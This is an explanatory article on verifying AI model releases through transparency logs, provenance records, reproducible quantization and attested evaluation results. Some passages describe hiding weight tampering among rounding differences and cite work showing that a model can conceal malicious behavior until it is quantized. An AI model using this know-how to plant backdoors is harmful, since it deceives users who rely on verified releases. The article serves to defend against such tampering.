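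Log replacement matters more for old signatures because an operator may eventually take a retired log offline. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the shutdown of some of the 2025 logs run by Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, weeks after the year ended. This causes little trouble for certificates, which expire quickly, but people may want to check a model card years later. Sigstore therefore advises signers to keep the inclusion proof with the signed files. An OMS signature made with Sigstore already contains this proof.

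### What a log entry contains

Rekor version 2 doesn't store attestations (signed statements). For an in-toto statement, current signing software sends the log only a digest of the signed string, the signature and the certificate or public key.

Suppose the developer signs and logs a statement linking the 81% model card to the weights, then deletes both the card and the statement from its website. The log still shows that `release@example.com` signed something with a certain digest. Anyone who saved the statement can hash it and prove that it is the document that was signed. If nobody saved it, the text can't be recovered from the digest. The card, statement, manifest and signature file therefore all have to be kept elsewhere, and somebody other than the developer, such as a regulator or a library, should hold at least one copy. Without the weights, these files usually take up less than a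 megabyte.

The short entries also make it hard to search for a second version of a model. The logged digest covers the whole signed string, so it differs from the root digest of the weights and the digest of the card. Searching the log for the example's root digest, 7d41...b8c6, will find nothing. The entry doesn't give the model's name either.

A log entry identifies the signer. In the example with the regulator, anyone who reads the log can see two entries from the developer's release account but has a statement for only one of them. The second entry could be for different weights, another model or a corrected card. The unexplained entry is a good reason to ask the developer for the missing statement, but it doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong.

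Developers could make such entries easier to interpret by reserving one signing identity for releases and publishing every statement they sign with it. Readers also have to accept only signatures made with that identity. Otherwise the developer could sign the regulator's version with a different identity, and the log would show only one entry under the expected one.

A log with more informative entries would be more useful here. Valsorda gives the example of an entry that contains a package's name, version and hash. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes a log of this kind that the Go programming language has for its packages. Go's download tool checks each new package against the digest in the log. If the log contained two digests for the same version of a package, anyone could see the conflict without having either file. A similar log for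 AI models would directly expose two sets of weights released under one version number.

### Watching the log

NVIDIA wanted to watch the log for entries forged under the release identity of AICR, a software project. Any entry that didn't come from a real release would mean somebody had compromised the project's login or key.

This was impossible in practice with Rekor v1. An automated job signs AICR's releases keylessly, so there is no email address or permanent key to search for, and the index doesn't support searches by the identity in the job's certificate. NVIDIA would have had to read every entry in the log, and it measured the log growing about 50 times faster than its monitor could read.

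Version 2 has no search index at all, but monitors can download its entries in bundles of 256. According to NVIDIA, this makes scanning about two orders of magnitude faster. Taken together, the two figures imply a scanning speed of roughly

$$\frac{100}{50} = 2$$

times the rate at which version 1 grows. A single program could therefore keep up even if everyone moved to version 2, though without much to spare. NVIDIA switched AICR's signing to the new log for this reason.

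This leaves a gap because a thief could submit a signature to version 1 instead. AICR's verification software accepts entries from both logs, so the signature would pass, and a monitor that reads only version 2 would miss it. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) describes a public copy of version 1 in BigQuery, Google's database service, that a monitor could search. The copy is much easier to search than the log itself, but anyone who finds nothing there still has to trust that the copy is complete and up to date.

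Most developers won't want to write their own monitor. Sigstore offers a free one, rekor-monitor, which checks that the log is append-only and looks for new entries under identities the user chooses. Trail of Bits, a security company, improved it in 2025 with funding from OpenSSF. It can now read version 2 of the log and check whether a certificate in an entry comes from a trusted authority. This check helps avoid false alarms, because someone can put another person's address on a certificate but can't get a trusted authority to sign it.

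Anyone with a GitHub repository can run rekor-monitor there using a ready-made workflow. Sigstore's *Rekor* still describes rekor-monitor's identity monitoring as a work in progress that supports a limited set of identities and entry types. Early in 2026, developers were working on rekor-watch, a website for monitoring Rekor. Trail of Bits had suggested a service of this kind, where users could sign up for alerts without running any software.

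Developers who monitor the log for their own identity can catch someone who steals it and signs with it, but they won't report themselves for signing two versions on purpose. Someone else has to look for that, such as a regulator with a list of major developers' release identities. rekor-monitor lets users choose which identities to follow, so the regulator could count the developers' entries without their cooperation. To learn what each entry refers to, it would need either their cooperation or a copy of the signed file from someone else.

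### Late warnings, missing models and exposed names

Monitoring reveals a bad signature only after somebody has made it. If a thief signs a malicious model at midnight and the developer's monitor runs at six in the morning, then for six hours people can download a model that has a valid signature and log entry. The developer can then warn users but can't remove the files from their computers. Cautious users could wait a day or two before running a new release, to give the developer time to notice and object.

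A log also contains only what people submit to it, so it has no record of weights that a developer releases unsigned or tests that a developer never discloses. A missing entry is informative only if the developer has promised to log every release. Even then, the promise has little force unless readers or download sites reject unlogged models, as browsers do with unlogged certificates.

Developers may have good reason to keep some signatures out of a public log, because keyless entries made by a person usually include an email address. Chainguard, a software security company, built a website for searching Rekor and later gave it to Sigstore. When announcing this, the author searched for their own email address and found 742 entries. Anyone else could have run the same search and seen when the author had signed things.

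Entries from automated jobs can reveal more about a company's plans, because they may identify the repository and workflow that produced the signature. If a repository is called `example-90b-medical`, its first log entry may reveal the project months before the company announces it. Even with a neutral name, a sudden run of entries could suggest that a release is near. The company can't delete the entries, since the log is built to make deletion detectable.

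A shared release address and uninformative repository names reduce the problem. For unreleased checkpoints, a developer can use a timestamp authority instead of a private log. The authority receives only a digest and doesn't have to publish it. The developer can later show the timestamp to prove that a checkpoint or test result existed on a certain date. But without a public log, outsiders couldn't tell how many other results the developer had timestamped.

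## Attesting how the weights were trained and converted

A logged signature shows who released the 140 GB of weights and roughly when, but not where they came from. The model card usually includes claims about their origin, such as that the developer trained only on licensed text or started from a particular earlier model. The developer can support these claims by signing a provenance record, which lists the inputs and the process that produced the files.

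### A provenance record for the example release

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software on its way from source code to finished program. It includes a provenance format for recording how a platform built the software. SLSA's definition of an artifact covers any fixed blob of data, so the format also works for weights.

A SLSA record is an in-toto statement with its own predicate type. Suppose the developer's last training run started from an earlier model, example-70b-base, and wrote out all 34 files of the release. With invented values and shortened digests and type names, the record could look like this:

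```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b", "digest": { "sha256": "7d41...b8c6" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:training-run:v1",
      "externalParameters": { "config": "runs/final.yaml", "seed": "1234" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training-code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1...77a0" } },
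        { "name": "data-manifest", "digest": { "sha256": "e05c...2b19" } },
        { "name": "example-70b-base", "digest": { "sha256": "38fd...c4e6" } },
        { "name": "training-container", "digest": { "sha256": "a1c7...905d" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "urn:example:cluster-a" },
      "metadata": {
        "startedOn": "2026-08-03T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-14T17:30:00Z"
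      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "training-log", "digest": { "sha256": "5f92...e3d8" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the root digest of the release, and `buildType` identifies the kind of process, so readers know how to interpret the other fields. Whoever started the run chose the external parameters. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so readers should compare them with what they expected and reject any they don't recognize. This run has only two external parameters, because the configuration file is in the code repository and the commit hash covers it. An optional field, `internalParameters`, can hold settings set by the platform.

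The resolved dependencies are the artifacts the run used: the training code, a manifest of the training data, the base model, and the container that packages the exact software environment. The builder ID identifies everything readers must trust to have run the job and recorded it correctly, including the hardware and staff. The metadata and byproducts mainly help investigators if something goes wrong.

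The data manifest is probably the most useful entry for checking a model card. Its digest commits the developer to one list of files without revealing the list. An auditor who later gets the list can confirm that it matches the digest and search it for material the developer claimed to have removed.

The record doesn't prove that the run used every listed file, or that it used no others. Even SLSA's highest level requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes filling part of this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders check a calculation without seeing its private inputs. Provenance would establish which datasets were eligible, and the proof would establish which batches and updates the run used.

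*Attesting LLM Pipelines* criticizes SLSA and Sigstore for largely overlooking data lineage and how models evolve. The example shows that SLSA's format can record both. But a developer could leave out the data manifest and still have a valid record.

### The build levels

SLSA also grades how well a platform protects the build and its record. In version 1.2, which SLSA's *Tracks* lists as current, the levels for builds are:

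| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the build, possibly unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The hosted platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build |

A level 1 record is trivial to forge. At level 2, according to SLSA's *Build*, forgery takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. This level therefore mainly deters people who could lose their jobs or face legal trouble. At level 3, the forger has to exploit a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

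At Level 3, the build must not have access to the key that signs the record. Builds must not influence each other, even within one project, and each must start in a fresh environment. The platform must not let anyone influence a running build remotely unless the record includes every such interaction.

The first draft of SLSA had a level 4, which called for complete lists of dependencies and for builds that give identical output when repeated. SLSA's developers dropped that level from version 1.0 but may bring some of it back.

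### Why training runs fit badly

When a programmer publishes new code on GitHub, GitHub's servers can build the program in a few minutes and sign a record of the build. GitHub has no particular stake in the program, so readers who doubt the programmer can still trust the record.

The developer of a large model often controls the training cluster, the signing key and the model card. SLSA's definition of a hosted platform includes dedicated infrastructure and excludes only individual workstations, so a private cluster can qualify. One of SLSA's examples has a small team certifying its own platform. A developer could therefore honestly claim level 3, and outsiders would still have only its word for what happened during the run. SLSA explicitly doesn't address producers who intentionally release malicious software, but it can reduce the risk from insiders at an organization that readers already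 trust. That protection is still useful, because a rogue employee or an intruder could otherwise add poisoned data to a run without leaving a trace in the record.

Training also takes much longer than a typical build. Over several months, machines fail, the run restarts from saved checkpoints, and engineers change settings or drop a bad batch of data. If an engineer logs in on day 40 to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), a level 3 record has to include the change. In later stages, the model often generates its own training examples, which no manifest can list in advance.

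It makes more sense to split the training run into segments and issue a record for each. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a format for such records, which it first developed to trace photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests treating each checkpoint as a separate model whose "ingredients" are the previous checkpoint and the training data. A reader could then trace the released weights back to the start of training and see when two releases share an early checkpoint.

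A platform can also avoid most of these problems by restricting what users can run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes one that trains models in managed containers, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record. Users must choose from approved workflows instead of supplying their own training code, because arbitrary code could bypass the recording. So far, the workflows cover classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. The paper presents the platform as a reference design, not a finished service. Developers of large language models write much of their own training code, so they would need a platform that can record code it doesn't control.

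### Why outsiders seldom repeat a run

Outsiders can often check ordinary software without a trusted platform by rebuilding the program and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai cite test results from Debian, a version of Linux, in which over 96% of packages were identical when rebuilt.

Repeating a training run is far more expensive. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word or piece of a word) in the training data. If the developer trained the 70-billion-parameter example on 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

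$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

A thousand GPUs that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 182 days. The outsider would also need the training data, which most developers keep private. SLSA similarly notes that owners of closed-source software rarely want to give several independent groups access to the code.

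Even then, the new weights probably wouldn't match. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. In *Floating Point and IEEE-754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*, Whitehead and Fit-Florea multiplied four pairs of numbers and added the products by three methods. They got 0.0559587515, 0.0559587478 and 0.0559588074, while the true answer begins 0.0559587528. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* reports that NVIDIA's documentation didn't specify the order of addition or the rounding in tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the matrix arithmetic. Each training step starts from the results of the last, so one different bit early on can change nearly every weight by the end. A developer with the same hardware and carefully controlled software can sometimes repeat a run exactly, but an outsider rarely has either.

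### Atlas

Special hardware could make a training record depend less on trust in the developer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can sign a report of which code and data it loaded. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that records training this way.

An attestation client runs alongside the training job. It hashes every dataset and model file that goes in or comes out, and tracks the settings. When the job ends, the client signs a record of these hashes and settings with a key that the TEE generated. The record includes a hash of the earlier record for each input, which links the stages into a chain. A modified version of Rekor stores the records and the expected digests. A verification service checks the signatures and digests, examines the hardware reports, and traces the chain as far back as the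 reader's policy requires.

The records are C2PA manifests, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes as sets of assertions about a file with a digital signature over them. The tools for making such manifests for models were so poor that Spoczynski and colleagues wrote their own, in about 2,300 lines of code. The TEE was Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50% compared with an unoptimized version. The paper calls these results preliminary and gives only the upper limits, not the run times. The tests were also small. They covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for BERT, an older language model, and for BGE rerankers, which sort search results and had base models of about 2 billion parameters.

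These tests are hard to extrapolate to the example release. If manifests cause most of the overhead, they might take up a smaller share of a months-long run. But a large run involves many GPUs in many machines, and Spoczynski and colleagues left distributed training and full GPU coverage for future work.

Atlas treats cloud providers, model hubs and developers as possible attackers, but excludes physical attacks on the hardware. That exclusion is reasonable if the developer rents its computers, but a developer that trains in its own data center has physical access to every machine and is also the party that outsiders most want to check. For convenience, the prototype also ran the verification service inside the attestation client. A real verifier should run it somewhere else.

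### Repeating a conversion

Quantization is much easier to repeat than training. It needs no training data, the source weights are often public, and an ordinary processor can do it. It can also run as a normal software build. For example, IBM's *gguf* repository has an automated process that converts the company's Granite models to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers, then tests and publishes them.

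Liu and Tsai's October 2026 study of quantized copies looked at files in this format. It treats a quantized file $Q$ as the output of a process $T$:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

$W$ is the source weights and $\theta$ is the recipe, which specifies how many bits each tensor gets. $C$ is a calibration file that indicates which weights matter most. $M$ covers the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata. $E$ is the environment: the version of the conversion software, the compiler that built it, the processor and the build settings.

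Liu and Tsai examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. They excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file from each, they checked whether the header and model card included everything an outsider would need to recreate the file bit for bit, and none of the 198 did. Nineteen cards gave the release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but no card gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used to make the file.

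This zero is less damning than it looks because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The source weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198 files, or 75%. That figure is an upper limit because it counts the parent's weights as the source for a fine-tuned model. If the repository has to include a full-precision GGUF file, the number drops to 111. An outsider can also guess the environment and check whether the digests match, which would have worked for at least three files.

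Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. All four came from one publisher and contained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. Each supplied a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, eight in total. The table shows how many came out with identical tensors:

| Files | From the card alone | Missing details added, x86 | Missing details added, arm64 |
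|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, while phones and newer Macs have arm64. The conversion program writes the calibration file's location on the publisher's computer into the metadata, so whole-file digests would have differed even where all the weights matched. The comparison therefore leaves out the metadata.

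One of the missing details was the recipe. The cards listed "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard preset, but for the Qwen3.5 models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, so 75 to 100 tensors per model differed from the preset. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate all 23 versions of the smallest model that the publisher offered. They couldn't recreate any from the preset name alone, but they could recreate all of them with the recipe, which they could read from the published file.

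The 4-bit file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose compiled code was tailored to the processor of the computer that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. The two failures on arm64 alone each came from a single tensor containing blocks of zeros that the two processor types encoded differently.

### Floating-point contraction

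The other missing detail was a compiler setting. Programs often compute $a \times b + c$. A processor can multiply and then add, rounding after each operation, or do both in one operation and round once. Replacing the two operations with one is called contraction.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with $a = 1.23$, $b = 4.56$ and $c = -5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088. With two roundings, the computer gets

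$$5.61 - 5.60 = 0.0100$$

and with one,

$$5.6088 - 5.60 = 0.00880$$

Rounding once is more accurate, but the problem is that the two results differ. In 4-bit conversion, the software stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale that turns the 4-bit codes back into approximate weights. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If the result above is the error for scale A, and scale B has an error of 0.0095, a computer that rounds twice picks B and a computer that rounds once picks A. The chosen scale affects the codes for the whole block.

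Compilers for arm64 often contract by default, but those for basic x86 processors can't, because these processors lack the combined instruction. Liu and Tsai converted one model with default builds on both, and the output differed in three of the four formats they tested. With contraction turned off, all four matched. Across three model sizes up to 14 billion parameters, contraction changed a larger share of bytes in larger models, so the effect would probably be at least as large for the example release.

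Turning contraction off barely affects how well a model predicts text. Liu and Tsai measured this as perplexity (lower is better) on a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity was 10.744 with contraction and 10.750 without it, an increase of 0.06% that could easily be chance. This is the effect of the compiler setting, not of quantization itself, and they measured it for only one model and one format. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

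### Why the calibration file needs a digest

To make a calibration file, the publisher runs the model on sample text and records how strongly each part of the network responds. The conversion software then uses the file to keep the weights that matter most closer to their original values.

An outsider with the same model and text may not get the same calibration file. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the publisher's file for the smallest Qwen model, using the same text and software release. Their file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, and turning off contraction didn't help. When they used their file instead of the publisher's, 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted model changed.

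The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself and record its digest. The digest shows which file the publisher used, but not whether the choice was sensible. Someone could choose sample text that makes the model worse at a particular task, and an outsider who repeated the conversion would get the same degraded model.

### Why close isn't good enough

An outsider who can't match a file exactly might accept one that is very close. Liu and Tsai studied how much tampering this would let through. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, contraction alone changed 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, mostly by tiny amounts. An outsider who doesn't know the original environment has to tolerate such differences. In their tests, an attacker could hide about two million small changes among these differences, or just under 0.2% of the weights, by spreading the changes evenly.

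A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Slightly adjusting the weights that represent a single token made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second attempt, with a factual question, also worked, but a third failed. None of the changes was large enough to trigger the statistical tests, but an exact comparison of digests would have detected them all.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker alters $m$ of $N$ blocks and a checker recreates $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

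$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

A 4-bit copy of the example release has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks are altered, the checker has to recreate about 8 million blocks, or 3% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If only one is altered, the checker has to recreate 95% of the blocks for the same chance, which is nearly as much work as repeating the whole conversion.

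### What a conversion manifest should record

A publisher's signature on the quantized file doesn't show that the copy is faithful, since a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored copy just as easily. The original developer's signature covers only the source weights. The publisher can sign a statement that links the two digests, but readers then depend on the publisher's honesty unless somebody repeats the conversion. A conversion manifest makes that possible by listing everything that affects the output:

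| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Digests of the developer's original weights and of any intermediate file | Ties the copy to a specific release |
| Number format of every tensor | The name of a preset may not match the actual recipe |
| Digest of the calibration file, and where to get it | A recomputed file will probably differ |
| Software release, compiler, processor type and build settings, including contraction | Each can change the weights |
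| Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | The GGUF file contains them too |
| Digests of the finished file and of its tensors | The tensor digests still match if only the metadata differs |

The intermediate file matters because GGUF publishers usually convert the developer's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file before quantizing them. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one model and got an identical file, so at least in that case, an outsider can check the chain back to the developer's release.

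Existing formats could hold all of this. A SLSA record could list the weights and calibration file as dependencies and the build settings as parameters. But Liu and Tsai found no signing or attestation specification that requires the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the environment. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, comes fairly close by recording a digest of the conversion program. The digest identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one for a different processor.

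Most users won't repeat a conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders do it and publish signed results, including mismatches, in an append-only log. A single honest rebuilder can expose a bad file if honest conversions always give the same output and users check the log. Some other quantization methods run on GPUs and may not be repeatable. If they aren't, a TEE could attest the conversion.

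Repeating the conversion also can't reveal a problem in the original weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can prepare a model whose malicious behavior stays hidden at full precision and appears only after conversion to GGUF. An honest conversion of that model produces a harmful copy, and everyone who repeats it will confirm that the copy is correct.

### Fine-tunes and adapters

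A fine-tuned copy needs a record of its base model and additional training data, both of which C2PA's guidance lists as ingredients. The publisher should identify the base model by its root digest. If the publisher started from a quantized copy, the record should also give that copy's digest.

The guidance treats adapters in the same way. According to the guidance, an adapter can't run without its base model and won't work with a different architecture. That leaves a gap, because software may load an adapter onto a later revision of the same model without an error, producing an untested combination. A program could prevent this by comparing the digest of the loaded base model's weights with the one in the adapter's record.

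Fine-tuning takes much less computing than the original training, so an outsider would often have the resources to repeat it, but private data and differences between GPUs remain obstacles. Merging an adapter into its base model is simpler to repeat because it takes only multiplication and addition. Anyone who has both sets of weights and knows the number format and rounding can redo the merge and compare digests.

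SLSA's levels don't carry over from one model to the next. A fine-tune can come from a level 3 platform even if its base model has no provenance, so readers have to check each record in the chain.

### How much of the original card still applies

The original model card's description of the training, parameter count and architecture remains true of a quantized copy. For a fine-tuned copy, the description of the training is still accurate but omits the fine-tuning. For example, a claim that the developer removed all medical records from the training data doesn't cover data that somebody else later used to fine-tune the model.

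The 81% on test T doesn't carry over to a quantized or fine-tuned copy. It may be a good prediction for a careful 8-bit conversion, but the loss at 4 bits is harder to predict, and fine-tuning can raise or lower the score. Safety results need even more caution, because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and *Mind the Gap* shows that full-precision tests can miss behavior that appears only in the quantized copy.

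Whoever publishes a copy should therefore give it a separate card. The new card can identify the original card by digest and list which of the original card's claims still hold, but any scores should come from tests on the copy.

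## Binding an evaluation result to the weights, the test code and the data

The 81% on the model card came from particular runs of test T, and those runs depended on much more than the weights. The evaluation package is everything needed to identify those runs, including the model's answers. An evaluator can sign a statement that links the package and the score to the root digest of the weights.

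### What goes into the package

A small change in any part of the package can affect the score. The harness in the first row is the program that sends questions to the model and collects its answers.

| Part | A small change that could move the score |
|---|---|
| Harness commit | A bug fix changes where the program cuts off long answers |
| Container | Newer inference software rounds differently |
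| Dataset version | The test's publisher corrects a dozen wrong answers |
| Prompt template | The template adds five worked examples |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes answers more random |
| Tool access | The model may use a calculator |
| Scorer | The program accepts "B" but not "(B)" |
| Judge model | A newer model grades the written answers more strictly |
| Raw outputs | Someone drops the questions that timed out |

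In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured some of these effects by testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They cite the figure in the last row for comparison.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, no worked examples | 51.4% |
| Same answers, leaving out those the scorer couldn't read | 57.4% |
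| 16-bit weights, no worked examples | 58.9% |
| Cited figure, five worked examples | 66.7% |

Someone could quote any of these as the model's MMLU score. The first two come from the same outputs, in which the model got 257 of 500 questions right. The prompt included an instruction, in capitals, to reply with A, B, C or D only, but roughly 52 answers were unreadable, and leaving them out raises the score by six points.

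The same 4-bit weights scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two other server setups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to random sampling, although their settings include a fixed random seed. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same result, so it is worth keeping the raw outputs. Anyone who has them can apply a different scorer without running the model again. If a hosted model judges the answers, the evaluator has no weights to hash and should record the judge's name, the date and every grade it gave.

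Popular harnesses save part of the package automatically. The 2025 versions of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness recorded a Git commit, the task versions, the random seeds and, for models from Hugging Face, the model repository's commit. The 2025 versions of Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recorded the settings and a transcript for each question. Neither program hashed the weight files, so an evaluator who loads weights from a local folder has to add the files' digests.

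### A statement for the 81%

For the example release, the evaluator's statement could look like this, with invented values and shortened digests and type names:

```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b", "digest": { "sha256": "7d41...b8c6" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:evaluation:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "test": "T",
    "plan": { "sha256": "b20d...6e17" },
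    "package": {
      "harness": { "gitCommit": "90ce...13fa" },
      "container": { "sha256": "4d7b...e852" },
      "dataset": { "sha256": "c6f1...07ad" },
      "promptTemplate": { "sha256": "18e9...b43c" },
      "settings": { "sha256": "f35a...920b" },
      "scorer": { "sha256": "6b08...d7e4" },
      "outputs": { "sha256": "e194...5c2f" }
    },
    "adapters": [],
    "result": { "metric": "accuracy", "questions": 500, "runs": 5, "mean": 0.81 }
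  }
}
```

The settings file covers sampling, tool access and the system prompt. The empty list of adapters means the runs used none. This test has no judge model. The evaluator wrote the plan before the first run.

in-toto already has a predicate for test results. It has an overall result, a list of configuration items, a web address, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced a warning. The configuration items can include digests, so most of the package would fit. But the format was made for software tests, which pass or fail, and it has no field for an accuracy of 81% or for the number of runs. An evaluator could get around this by defining a test called "at least 80% on T" and listing it as passed. That is enough for a program that decides whether to deploy a model, but a reader of the card would want the actual score.

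Custom predicates are allowed. The security company Xygeni, for example, adds several of its own to the standard ones in its *attestation format*. However, other people's software can't interpret a custom predicate until they agree on its fields.

### Why the score has its own signature

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the model-signing project's issue tracker, the contributor ralphbean argues against putting the evaluation statement in the release folder and covering it with the OMS signature. People make new claims about a model long after its release, such as the results of a security scan or an outside audit. If the model signature covers a single file containing all the claims, adding a claim changes the file's digest and breaks the signature.

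*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a companion proposal by ralphbean, describes a company that downloads a model. The company's quality team doesn't want to rely on the model card's performance figures, so it runs its own tests and adds a signed result. The company's software checks for that result before serving the model. Every statement has the model's root digest as its subject, so the statements don't have to mention each other. If the developer's signature had covered the other statements, the company couldn't have dropped one without also dropping the signature.

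When statements are separate, someone can delete one and leave the model signature valid. ralphbean answers that readers can set a policy that requires certain statements from certain signers. If the policy requires a result on test T from a named evaluator, the reader would notice that result's deletion, but not the deletion of a damaging result from an evaluator they had never heard of. They might find such a result by searching a public log, but only after learning whose entries to look for.

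### Committing to a secret test

Some evaluators keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They may still want to prove later that they didn't change the questions after seeing the model's answers. Publishing a digest of the test set in advance would prove this, but it would also let anyone check a guess at the contents. If the evaluator publishes a separate digest of the correct answer to each four-option question, an outsider can find each answer in at most four guesses. A digest of the whole file is safer, but a developer who suspects that the test set is a lightly edited public test can hash likely versions until one matches.

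The remedy is a salt, a random string $s$ that the evaluator generates and keeps secret. The evaluator publishes

$$C = H(s \,\|\, D)$$

where $D$ is the test set. With a 256-bit salt, even someone who guesses $D$ exactly can't confirm it, because they would also have to guess $s$. The evaluator later reveals both, and anyone can recompute $C$. To substitute different questions, the evaluator would have to find a collision. The salt needs a fixed length, since otherwise the evaluator could move the boundary between $s$ and $D$ and claim that the first few bytes of the test were part of the salt.

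An evaluator who wants to reveal a few sample questions can use a Merkle tree with one question per leaf. Each question then needs its own salt, because the proof for one question includes the hash of its neighbor, and without a salt a reader could check guesses at the neighboring question against that hash.

*Hashmarks* proposes a related protocol for testing models on dangerous subjects without exposing the correct answers. A commitment only fixes the contents of such a secret test, so someone still has to judge whether the test is good. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a score on a private benchmark carries no information by itself. They suggest using a hash of the benchmark to show that two models were tested on the same one, which at least makes their scores comparable.

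A test also stops being secret from the developer once the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's API. A contract may forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator has no technical way to check whether the developer complies.

### Picking the best of many runs

Suppose the model really averages 79% on T, and separate runs vary around this figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best of $n$ has an expected score of

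$$79\% + e_n \times 1\%, \qquad e_5 \approx 1.16, \quad e_{27} \approx 2.00$$

A developer who runs the test five times and reports the best result would expect to report about 80.2%. With 27 runs, the expected best result is 81%, and every signature and digest for that result can be genuine.

The number 27 comes from Meta, which tested that many private variants on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) before releasing Llama 4, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode without naming Meta and says the company published the top scorer. Choosing among different models can inflate a score more than choosing among reruns of one model, because some variants may suit the test better than others.

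Writing a plan and logging it before the first run limits this. In the example, the plan would give the root digest of the weights and the digests of the harness, dataset and settings. It would also commit the evaluator to five runs, to reporting their mean, and to publishing by a certain date even if the score is disappointing. If the plan is secret, it needs a salt, because its wording may be easy to guess. The signed result includes the plan's digest. A reader can check that the plan is older than the runs and that the evaluator followed it, and can ask why if the date passes without a result.

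The log can't reveal runs that had no publicly logged plan. A developer could test 27 checkpoints privately, pick the best, and only then log a plan to test it. A developer could also log several plans under different identities and publish only the best result.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about training, helps with the first problem by having the developer commit to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test sequences. The developer then can't tune the checkpoint to those sequences. Public tests lack this protection, although the evaluator can draw the random seed from a public source after logging the plan. That stops the developer from choosing a favorable seed, but not from training on T's questions or choosing the checkpoint that does best on T.

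### How trusted hardware attests a run

The signature on the evaluation statement doesn't show that anyone ran the test. Outsiders who have the weights can repeat it. If the weights are closed or the questions are secret, they need other evidence that the test was run.

One source of evidence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated hardware that Atlas uses to record training. A TEE, also called an enclave, encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. Trask and colleagues explain how a distant party can check what is running inside, a procedure called remote attestation:

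1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes are called measurements.
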